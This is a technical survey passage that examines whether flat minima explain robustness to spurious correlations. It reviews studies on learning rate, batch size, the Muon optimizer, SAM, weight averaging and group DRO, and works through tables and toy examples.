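SAM adds a step that searches for flat minima, but ordinary training settings also affect flatness. Gradient descent is stable only up to a certain curvature, and raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers that limit from 2,000 to 20. Smaller batches make each gradient noisier, and the noise can push the weights out of a sharp minimum where the full gradient would keep them. A large learning rate or small batches should therefore lead to flatter minima. If flatness protects against spurious correlations, these settings should also reduce reliance on spurious features.

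### Learning rate and unbiased accuracy

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate on datasets where a core feature always predicts the training label and a simpler spurious feature usually does. Their Colored MNIST has ten digits and ten colours. Double MNIST shows two digits side by side, and the dimmer one is the label. In both datasets, the spurious feature (the colour or the brighter digit) is wrong for 2.5% of training images.

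In the other datasets, the spurious feature is usually wrong for 10% of examples. MNIST-CIFAR joins a photograph, which determines the label, to a digit, which is the spurious feature. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the type of corruption usually predicts the object. In the parity task, the label depends on whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, and checking a shorter list usually gives the same answer.

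The researchers mostly kept the learning rate constant and trained each network until it classified every training example correctly. They then measured its unbiased accuracy, meaning its accuracy on test data where the spurious feature is independent of the label. The table gives the lowest and highest values, in per cent, over each range of learning rates.

| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest | Highest |
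|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 55.3 | 85.7 |
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7 | 86.4 |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.1 | 85.4 | 95.6 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
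| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.5 | 35.2 | 47.8 |

Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues put the largest effect at about 50 percentage points, which matches the result for ResNet-50 on Double MNIST. On Colored MNIST, the effect grew with network size, from 3 points to 31. It was negligible for the fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR, although the researchers tried only a tenfold range of rates there and made the spurious feature wrong for 25% of the images. They also excluded rates at which training diverged or test accuracy dropped sharply, so the benefit does not extend to arbitrarily large rates.

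The pattern also appeared in a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% as the learning rate varied from 0.0000001 to 0.0001. In the networks fine-tuned from CLIP, by contrast, a low learning rate probably helped by preserving robust pretrained features. Whether a large rate helps may therefore depend on what the network has already learned.

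Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large learning rates improve accuracy on ordinary datasets partly by reducing reliance on hidden spurious features. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained at higher rates relied less on the background, according to a method that estimates each pixel's contribution to a prediction. Their example images are weaker evidence because they chose ones that most high-rate networks classified correctly and most low-rate networks got wrong.

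### Confident mistakes on the exceptions

Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation based on the size of the network's scores. Early in training, a network tends to follow the spurious feature at any learning rate, so it misclassifies the examples where that feature points to the wrong label. A large learning rate makes the weights and scores grow quickly, and the network becomes confident in these mistakes. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily and confident correct answers hardly at all, so the misclassified examples come to dominate the loss.

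Suppose a two-class dataset has 975 images where the spurious feature matches the label and 25 where it doesn't. The network always scores the class indicated by the spurious feature higher, by the margin in the first column. The last column compares how strongly the two groups change the scores during training, which depends on the probability the network gives the wrong class.

| Margin | Exceptions' share of the loss | Exceptions' share of the push on the scores |
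|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 62% | 34% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

At a margin of 5, most of the gradient comes from the exceptions, although they make up only 2.5% of the data. This reduces the network's reliance on the spurious feature. With a small learning rate, the margin grows slowly, and the network can memorize the exceptions while still using the spurious feature for all other examples.

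Barsbey and colleagues found that unbiased accuracy correlated strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training. In a network trained on Colored MNIST, they also saw one neuron rely increasingly on colour, then less after a large update. Both observations fit the explanation, but the learning rate affects much besides the exceptions' share of the loss. A stronger test would keep the rate low and weight the exceptions more heavily, to give them the same influence as at a high rate.

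### Batch size and other settings

Other settings can have a similar effect. Barsbey and colleagues varied one setting at a time for ResNet-18, and the table gives the lowest and highest unbiased accuracy in per cent. Momentum carries part of each update over to the next, and focal loss gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly.

| Setting | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
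|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2 | 24.3–47.5 | 88.1–96.4 |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3 | 26.0–46.2 | 85.4–96.6 |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2 | 25.9–46.4 | 85.6–95.7 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 71.7–89.7 | 24.2–47.1 | 86.8–97.1 |
| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8 | 25.9–40.4 | 85.0–95.9 |
| Adaptive SAM | 68.7–91.0 | 26.3–34.1 | 85.7–95.8 |

Batch sizes apparently ranged from three to 100 images. The lowest accuracies are close to those of networks trained with the usual batch of 100 at a low learning rate, so smaller batches seem to have improved accuracy. A high learning rate stands out more for its combination of benefits than for its accuracy alone, because it also produced networks that kept more of their accuracy after the researchers removed neurons. Adding a weight penalty at a high learning rate raised accuracy slightly further, to 94.3% on Colored MNIST.

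Adaptive SAM is the only method in the table designed to find flat minima. It did about as well as the others on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, but on MNIST-CIFAR it gained at most 8 points, compared with 23 from changing the learning rate. If flatness were the main cause of the improvement, we would expect adaptive SAM to do better there.

The gain on Colored MNIST also differs from Ji and colleagues' finding that SAM lowered worst-group accuracy on a two-class version of the dataset. The two results are hard to compare because Barsbey and colleagues tried radii from 0.01 to 10 and seem to have started from a low learning rate, which left more room for improvement.

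### Muon and a spurious pixel

Changing the optimizer can also change which feature a network learns, even when the spurious feature matches the label in every training example. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared SGD with Muon. SGD takes larger steps in directions where the gradient is larger, while Muon splits the update to each weight matrix into separate directions and gives them all about the same size.

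They first describe the difference in a two-layer network without activation functions. Suppose the training data contain two features with strengths 4 and 1. Gradient descent learns the stronger one first, in roughly a quarter of the time the weaker one takes. A simplified version of Muon learns both at the same speed, so after time t the strength learned for a feature of strength s is

min(t², s)

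At t = 1, Muon has fully learned the weaker feature and a quarter of the stronger one. It therefore lacks the form of simplicity bias in which a network learns one feature at a time.

To test this in a nonlinear network, the researchers added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image. The pixel's position always indicated the label, so a small convolutional network could classify the images by the digit or by the pixel. They then tested the network on digits without the pixel and on digits whose pixel indicated the wrong label.

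With the pixel at its default intensity of 1, the network trained with SGD relied only on the digit for longer than the one trained with Muon, and it reached a higher peak accuracy on ordinary digits. By the end of training, when the digit and the pixel disagreed, the SGD network's predictions matched the digit more often, while the Muon network's matched the pixel more often. With a bright enough pixel, the Muon network reached the higher peak accuracy instead.

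The explanation follows from the linear model. When the pixel is dim, the digit is the stronger feature, so SGD learns it first and Muon learns the pixel along with it. When the pixel is bright, SGD learns the pixel first, while Muon still learns something about the digit. Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that neither optimizer is always better when the data has spurious features, contrary to earlier claims that simplicity bias puts SGD at a disadvantage.

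Strength here means the pixel's brightness, since the pixel predicted the label perfectly throughout. The mechanism proposed by Barsbey and colleagues can't explain the result, because no training image contradicted the pixel. Peak accuracy is also an optimistic measure of both optimizers, because stopping training at the peak would require images without the spurious pixel.

### Small batches and simplicity bias

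Muon's tendency to learn features together depends on batch size. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that noise from small batches can restore sequential learning. They study a two-layer linear network in which each feature develops separately. If θ is the strength learned so far and s is the feature's strength in the data, full-batch Muon without momentum follows

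dθ/dt = √θ · sign(s − θ)

The sign is 1 until the network has learned the feature, so a strong feature grows no faster than a weak one. With small batches, random noise sometimes reverses the sign. It does so less often when the gradient is large, so the average update again depends on the size of the gradient:

dθ/dt = √θ · erf((s − θ)/√(2σ²L))

L is the loss, σ sets the amount of noise, and erf is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For example, suppose two features have gradients of 4 and 1. Without noise, both gradients have a sign of 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the average signs are 0.31 and 0.08, so the stronger feature receives almost four times as large a push.

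This effect is specific to optimizers like Muon. In the same model, noise doesn't change the average update of gradient descent. The model assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction. With two layers, it produces less pronounced delays between features than simulations with actual small batches do. The delays become more pronounced with more layers.

In experiments with vision and language models, Jacobs and Burkholz found that smaller batches gave representations of lower effective rank, as they would expect if smaller batches favored simple solutions. A lower rank doesn't show whether the network kept a core feature or a spurious one. However, the theory and the pixel experiment together suggest that reducing the batch size should make Muon behave more like SGD, which would help with a dim pixel and hurt with a bright one. Researchers could test this by repeating the pixel experiment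 with several batch sizes.

### Spectral gradient descent and memorized examples

The effect of the optimizer also depends on how the misleading features are arranged. In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) study the idealized full-batch form of Muon on a linear classifier whose inputs are matrices. Each input contains a signal shared by its class and its own random perturbation, which they call a shortcut. Unlike a spurious feature, this perturbation is unrelated to the true label, so the classifier can use it only to memorize individual examples, including mislabeled ones.

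They compare two arrangements of the perturbations. In one, the perturbations all share a direction, as if each image had one altered pixel that was always in the same column. In the other, they point in many directions, as if the altered pixel could be anywhere. In a simulation with 100 examples, each training label had a 45% chance of being wrong. Spectral gradient descent and ordinary gradient descent both fitted these labels after one update. With a shared direction, spectral gradient descent eventually classified new examples almost perfectly, while ordinary gradient descent stayed close to chance. With dispersed directions, ordinary gradient descent did substantially better.

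Spectral gradient descent limits the size of the update in each direction. This also limits how much the classifier can memorize when the perturbations share a direction. When they are dispersed, the classifier memorizes along many directions, and each receives as large an update as the signal.

For perturbations with a shared direction, the final test error falls exponentially, up to constants, with

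D · min(1/n, S²/λ²)

Here n is the number of examples, D the number of dimensions available to the perturbations, S the strength of the signal and λ the strength of the perturbations. With n = 100, D = 100,000 and S = 1, this quantity is 1,000 at λ = 10, 6.4 at λ = 125 and 0.1 at λ = 1,000. Stronger perturbations therefore bring the error close to chance. More dimensions reduce the error, because the perturbation in a new example then overlaps less with the memorized perturbations.

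Braun and colleagues also show that one step of spectral gradient descent can fit all the training labels and generalize well, but that further training makes the classifier worse. These results don't concern flat minima, because the loss in their setting keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum.

### Separating flatness from other changes

Training settings influence which feature a network uses, but they change several things besides flatness. The learning rate affects how quickly the scores grow, and Muon changes the order in which the network learns features. Researchers would at least need to measure flatness before attributing a gain in robustness to it.

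Barsbey and colleagues plot the loss around networks trained at two learning rates and with focal loss, but they report no sharpness values. They mention "initial evidence for wide minima" at large learning rates, alongside greater use of core features. Without sharpness measurements across their networks, it is impossible to tell whether the flatter ones were more robust, so the results do not establish that flatness caused the robustness.

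A high learning rate seems to provide most of its benefit early in training. When Barsbey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 and then reduced it to 0.001, about 1,000 updates at the higher rate (two passes through the data, with batches of 100) were enough for almost the full benefit. On Colored MNIST, higher initial rates still helped when they cut the rate tenfold after 1,000 updates. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that using SAM only early in training had little effect on test error.

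Lowering the learning rate later in training allows the network to move to a sharper minimum. If it does and the network remains robust, the flatness of the final minimum cannot explain the robustness. If the minimum stays flat, flatness remains a possible cause.

The pixel experiment poses another problem for the flatness explanation, which would require Muon to find the sharper minimum when the pixel is dim and the flatter one when it is bright. This is possible, because changing the images changes the loss landscape, but the order in which each optimizer learns the features already explains the reversal.

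## Flatness across several environments: error bounds and methods

The experiments so far measured or changed the flatness of the loss averaged over the whole training set. A stronger proposal is that all environments or groups should share the same minimum, and that it should be flat in each of them. A solution that relies on a shortcut should fail this test, because its loss would be high or steep in groups where the shortcut doesn't hold. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this idea. The method needs group labels as well as a search for flat minima, so its results depend on both.

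### How an average hides a steep group

Suppose a network has a single weight w and its training data contain two groups. The majority group, with 99% of the examples, has the loss ½w², and the minority group, with the other 1%, has the loss 25w². Both losses are smallest at w = 0. The pooled loss, averaged over all examples, has a curvature of 1.49 there, so the minimum looks flat even though the minority's curvature is 50.

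The groups may also have different minima. If the minority's loss is 25(w − 1)², the pooled loss is lowest at about w = 0.34. The pooled curvature is still 1.49, because moving one group's minimum does not change it.

| | Majority | Minority | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 1 | 50 | 1.49 |
| Rise after a step of 0.2 from a shared minimum | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Loss at the pooled minimum when the groups' minima differ | 0.06 | 11.0 | 0.17 |

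Ordinary SAM uses the pooled loss, so it would not detect either problem. Waterbirds has a similar imbalance, since waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of its training images.

### What an error bound can promise after a shift

Several theorems connect flatness to error on a new distribution. The best known comes from *SWAD* (2021), in which Cha, Chun and colleagues study generalization to new domains. For a single training distribution D, a target distribution T and a loss between 0 and 1, it has this form:

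E_T(w) ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ γ of L(w + ε) + ½Div(D, T) + max over k of √[(vₖ log(N/vₖ) + log(M/δ))/N]

The terms are:

- E_T(w) is the expected loss on the target distribution.
- The first term on the right is the highest training loss within distance γ of the weights.
- Div(D, T) is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that D and T give to the same event.
- The last term accounts for the finite training set. N is the number of examples, δ the probability that the bound fails, and M the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover the space of possible weights. The VC dimension vₖ measures how many different labellings the networks in ball k can produce.

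A flat minimum allows a larger γ, and so a smaller M, without raising the first term. With p weights, M is roughly (width of the weight space / γ)^p. For a million weights, 50,000 examples and a weight space ten times as wide as γ, log(M)/N is 46, so the last term is at least 6.8. Doubling γ lowers this to 5.7, but the bound is still uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

The middle term does not depend on the weights, so flatness cannot shrink it. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of training images and 50% of test images. If nothing else changes, the largest difference in probability between the two distributions is 0.45, and so is ½Div. A network that uses only the background is wrong on 5% of images from the training distribution and 50% from the test distribution, so its error rises by 0.45. The error of a network that uses only the bird does not rise, but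 the bound adds 0.45 for both networks. The bound therefore can't show that a network at a flat minimum uses the right feature.

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2026) adapt this bound to data augmentation. They replace the first term with the average loss on augmented images, and γ depends on how large a neighbourhood of each original image the augmented copies cover. The distance term stays the same, and it is especially unhelpful for the shifts they test, such as added noise or blur. If one could always tell a corrupted image from a clean one, ½Div would be 1, which is already the highest possible loss.

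Their derivation helps show which shifts flatness might cover. They show that a small change to the input has the same effect on a network's output as some change to its weights. If the loss stays at zero throughout a large enough ball of weights, it must therefore also stay at zero for small changes to the training inputs. For their CIFAR-100 network, matching an input change takes a weight change up to about three times as long, so SAM's usual radius of 0.05 would cover input changes of length about 0.017. With pixel values between 0 and 1, repainting half of a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.3 per value is a change of about 12, which is too large for the linear approximation behind the result to hold.

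*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) divides the possible inputs into regions and uses curvature to bound how much the loss can vary within each region. This suits shifts that keep each input close to a training example. Changing a bird's background from a lake to a forest would probably put the image in a different region, unless the regions were so large that the bound became loose.

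### Flatness and augmentation

Yoo and Yoon also tested whether augmentations that stay close to the original image produce flatter and more robust networks. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The second column is the share of augmented images within a distance of 0.5 of the original. The first sharpness measure depends on how much random noise the weights tolerate, and the second on the most harmful small change to them. Higher values of either measure mean sharper minima.

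| Augmentation | Close copies | Sharpness, random noise | Sharpness, worst change | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 168.8 | 40.9 | 30.54% |
| AugMix | 9.6% | 117.2 | 25.2 | 15.24% |
| RandAugment | 3.9% | 110.8 | 24.5 | 19.65% |
| PixMix | 0.15% | 102.9 | 26.6 | 10.60% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 67.7 | 55.6 | 31.92% |
| StyleAug | 0% | 122.8 | 130.6 | 30.50% |

The three methods that produce the most close copies gave flatter networks by both measures and much lower error. Among these three, PixMix had the lowest error even though it produced about one sixtieth as many close copies as AugMix. DeepAugment gave the flattest network by the first measure but did not reduce the error. On ImageNet, AugMix made the network flatter by every measure Yoo and Yoon used, but error on corrupted images only fell from 69.37% to 69.34%. DeepAugment lowered it to 56.68%.

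Augmentation also adds new kinds of images to the training data, some of which resemble the test corruptions, so flatness may not be what lowers the error. The corruptions are unrelated to the label, and the experiments include no spurious feature.

### Averaging weights and comparing gradients

The method in *SWAD* looks for flat minima by averaging weights from different points in training. Training rarely settles at the bottom of a valley in the loss but moves back and forth across it. If the loss is 25w², for example, weights of 0.2 and −0.2 each have a loss of 1, while their average has a loss of zero. SWAD averages weights more densely than an older method, stochastic weight averaging, and Cha and colleagues report that it reaches flatter minima.

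They tested it on five benchmarks for generalization to new domains. It performed better than existing methods, and combining it with some of them improved their results. They also argue that methods that raise accuracy on the original distribution without seeking flatness, such as mixing pairs of training images, can't guarantee good accuracy on new domains. Their theorem implies that flatness can't guarantee it either when the distance term is large.

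The gain from averaging may not come from flatness. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues argue in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) that SAM finds flatter minima than weight averaging but does worse on new domains. If flatness were the main cause, SAM should do better. Kim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that weight averaging may not be robust when some groups are rare, the setting closest to Waterbirds.

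*Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo and colleagues, 2020) keeps only the gradient components whose signs agree across environments, whereas SWAD's averaging does not use the differences between environments. Suppose a network has one weight for a core feature and one for a spurious feature. The gradient is (−1, −4) in one environment and (−1, 1) in another. Descending the average gradient, (−1, −1.5), would increase the spurious weight faster than the core weight. The signs agree only for the core weight, so the method uses (−1, 0) instead and the spurious weight does not change.

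This works only if the gradients from different environments point in different directions. If colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, both gradients will initially push the network towards using colour, and the rule will let the network learn it.

### Worst-group training with a flatness term

Sagawa and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. It minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. In the one-weight example with separate minima, it would move w from the pooled minimum at 0.34, where the minority's loss is 11, to 0.88, where both groups have a loss of 0.38.

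Large networks can fit every training example, which leaves almost no training loss in any group and so no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO helped in this case only with stronger regularization, such as a larger weight penalty or early stopping. Flatness could be useful here because it can distinguish between solutions that all have zero training loss.

Kim and colleagues' method, ASGDRO, combines group DRO with adaptive SAM:

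minimize over w: max over groups g, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_g(w + ε)

The adaptive version scales each weight's change to its size. In practice, each update has three steps:

1. Climb from the current weights to a nearby point where the pooled loss is higher.
2. Measure each group's loss at that point, multiply the group's importance by exp(γL_g), and rescale the importances so that they add up to 1. Here γ is a step size, not the radius in the error bound.
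3. Compute the gradient of the weighted loss at that point and apply it to the original weights.

Without the climb, this method is group DRO. For example, if two groups start with equal importance, their losses stay at 0.1 and 2.1, and γ is 0.01, the group with the higher loss has 88% of the importance after 100 updates.

In the one-weight example, a step of 0.1 away from group DRO's solution can raise the minority's loss from 0.38 to 1.25. With ρ = 0.1, the full objective is minimized at w = 0.95 instead, where no such step raises either group's loss above 0.55. The worst-group loss at the solution itself is slightly higher, at 0.45 instead of 0.38.

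The three-step version can miss this. At w = 0.88, the pooled loss rises towards larger w because the majority dominates it. The climb therefore moves closer to the minority's minimum, lowering the minority's loss to 0.01, and the calculation never includes the steep side of the minority's valley. Drawing equally from both groups, as Kim and colleagues did in one experiment, would reverse the direction of the climb here. They used a separate climb for each environment only in a toy example. In an earlier draft, Kim, Lim and Song explain that SAM's measure of flatness depends on the size of the loss, so separate climbs could distort the groups' relative importance.

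### Why a shared flat minimum might use several features

Kim and colleagues want a network to learn several core features, because some may be missing from a new image. A network that recognizes waterbirds only by their feet will fail when the feet are underwater, but one that also uses the beak and tail may succeed. Group DRO's objective does not reward learning all three if one is enough to fit every group.

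They argue that flatness provides a reason. Their theorem concerns a linear model with p core features that all equal 1, so any weights that add up to 1 give the same output. Under the theorem, the objective favors giving each feature the weight 1/p.

The theorem assumes ordinary steps of length at most ρ, but its conclusion doesn't follow for these steps. The model's output depends only on the sum of the weights, so the same step has the same effect however the weights divide that sum. The preference does appear with adaptive steps, which the method uses in practice. The table shows the largest rise in squared-error loss for a model with two core features and one spurious feature, all equal to 1, when the correct output is 1 and ρ is 0.1.

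| Weights (core, core, spurious) | Ordinary step | Adaptive step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.015 | 0.0050 |
| (½, ½, 0) | 0.015 | 0.0025 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.015 | 0.0017 |

The solution in the last row is the flattest, although it uses the spurious feature. In the appendix proof of *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, Kim and colleagues avoid this outcome by assuming that training has already removed all spurious features. The group losses can remove them. In a group where the spurious feature is −1, the last solution outputs ⅓ instead of 1 and has a loss of 0.22, while the second solution still has zero loss. In this model, group labels exclude the spurious feature, and flatness then spreads the weight over the core features.

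The appendix also describes a way flatness itself could remove spurious features. It relies on a finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues that, in a small ReLU network, SAM lowers the activity of every active neuron and switches some off. Kim and colleagues suggest that the most active neurons tend to encode spurious features when a group's loss is high. That may often be true, but SAM's effect on a neuron does not depend on which kind of feature the neuron encodes.

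Kim and colleagues use a toy example to argue that group DRO ignores flatness. Two environments have bowl-shaped losses with different centres, and the second bowl is either wide or narrow in one direction. They report that group DRO reaches the same loss in both cases, while ASGDRO has a good solution only when the bowl is wide. However, their formula also makes the narrow bowl 6.3 times as deep, so the example changes depth and flatness together. With the parameters they give, group DRO's lowest possible loss is about 0.07 with the wide bowl and 0.09 with the narrow one.

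### A benchmark with two core features

Kim and colleagues created Heterogeneous Colored MNIST to test whether networks learn more than one core feature. Each of its two classes has its own digit shape and colour, and both always match the label. The spurious feature is the position of a small box, which matches the label in 95% of training images but usually indicates the wrong class in test images.

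The experiment nearly separates the effect of flatness from that of group weighting, because it tests each alone and both together. Adaptive SAM provides flatness without group labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Colour, shape and box | Colour and shape | Shape and box | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.1 | 98.8 | 34.6 | 57.4 |
| Adaptive SAM | 98.6 | 98.1 | 34.8 | 57.1 |
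| Group DRO | 99.95 | 99.9 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| ASGDRO | 99.9 | 99.8 | 66.6 | 69.2 |

All four methods learned colour, the easier core feature. When the researchers removed colour, the networks trained without group labels relied on the box and scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Flatness alone did not change this, while group weighting raised accuracy by 23 points.

Adding flatness to group weighting raised accuracy by another 9 points with the box and 8 without it. This fits the linear model, in which flatness and group weighting have separate effects. The result is uncertain, though, because ASGDRO's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 6 points across the three training runs. The researchers also tried four values of ρ for ASGDRO, which gave it more chances to do well than group DRO had.

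### How much group labels contribute

The table makes the same four-way comparison on datasets with stronger shortcuts, giving worst-group accuracy in per cent. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the spurious features are mentions of groups such as Muslims or women. In MNLI, words like "no" and "never" tend to appear when two sentences contradict each other. The MNLI results come from the earlier draft.

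| Dataset | Standard training | Adaptive SAM | Group DRO | ASGDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0 | 34.1 | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 72.4 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 46.5 | 87.2 | 91.0 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 58.9 | 70.0 | 71.8 |
| MNLI | 67.9 | 68.6 | 77.7 | 79.0 |

Group DRO alone achieved between 88% and 97% of ASGDRO's improvement over standard training. Flatness alone achieved nearly half of that improvement on Colored MNIST and about a third on Waterbirds, but little or none on CelebA and MNLI. Even on Colored MNIST, the network trained with adaptive SAM had worst-group accuracy well below chance. The benefit on Waterbirds conflicts with Ji and colleagues' experiment, in which adaptive SAM lowered worst-group accuracy by 14 points.

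ASGDRO, which adds a search for flat minima to group DRO, improved on group DRO by 0.8 to 5.6 points. The largest gain was on Colored MNIST, where 25% of the labels don't match the digit, so a network that uses only the digit can't score much above 75%. ASGDRO almost reached that limit.

Some of these gains may come from tuning. Kim and colleagues took the results for standard training and group DRO from earlier papers, but tuned ASGDRO themselves, trying seven values of ρ as well as tuning other settings. On Waterbirds, the gain of 0.8 points is smaller than group DRO's standard deviation of 1.1. LISA, a method that mixes training examples and has no flatness term, reached 73.3% on Colored MNIST and 72.6% on CivilComments, where it beat ASGDRO. Adaptive SAM also benefited somewhat from group labels, because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its worst-group accuracy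 on validation data.

The appendix's Hessian measurements on Waterbirds show that group weighting also accounts for most of the flatness. The table gives the largest eigenvalue for the majority and minority groups.

| Method | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 990 | 4,894 |
| Adaptive SAM | 972 | 5,475 |
| Group DRO | 131 | 447 |
| ASGDRO | 107 | 342 |

The standard network had the same problem as the one-weight example. Its minority loss was about five times as steep as its majority loss. Adaptive SAM did not fix this. Group DRO, which does not optimize for flatness, reduced the minority's eigenvalue by 91%, and adding the flatness term reduced it by another 23%.

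A shared flat minimum therefore goes together with high worst-group accuracy here, but the flatness may result from robustness rather than cause it. Once a network classifies minority examples by the core feature, it no longer has to fit them as exceptions, which could make their loss less steep. The eigenvalues also depend on the scale of the weights and the network's confidence, and Group DRO's stronger regularization may change both.

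The balance is different when environments differ mainly in appearance. Kim and colleagues also tested ASGDRO on the WILDS collection, which includes tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17), satellite photographs (FMoW), product reviews (Amazon) and microscope images of cells (RxRx1). The last row of the table gives the average over five DomainBed datasets. Scores are percentage accuracies, measured on the worst region for FMoW and at the 10th percentile of reviewers for Amazon.

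| Benchmark | Standard training | Group DRO | ASGDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 68.4 | 81.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 30.8 | 35.0 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 32.2 |
| DomainBed | 63.3 | 60.7 | 65.9 |

Group weighting alone lowered every score, while ASGDRO raised them all. On DomainBed, GSAM, a variant of SAM that does not use domain labels, averaged 65.1%, so flatness without group weighting came close to ASGDRO. The baselines again come from earlier papers with different training setups. When all methods adapted the same pretrained model, the averages were 72.6% without either technique, 72.9% with group DRO and 74.0% with ASGDRO. ASGDRO's lead over group DRO shrank from 1.1 points to 0.3 when the settings were chosen using images from the test domain.

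Flatness thus seems to help most on benchmarks where the environments differ mainly in appearance, and least where a rare group contradicts a strong shortcut. In the second case, training also needs a way to identify the examples that break the shortcut. Group labels provide this directly, much as data from several environments did in Ahuja and colleagues' analysis of compression.
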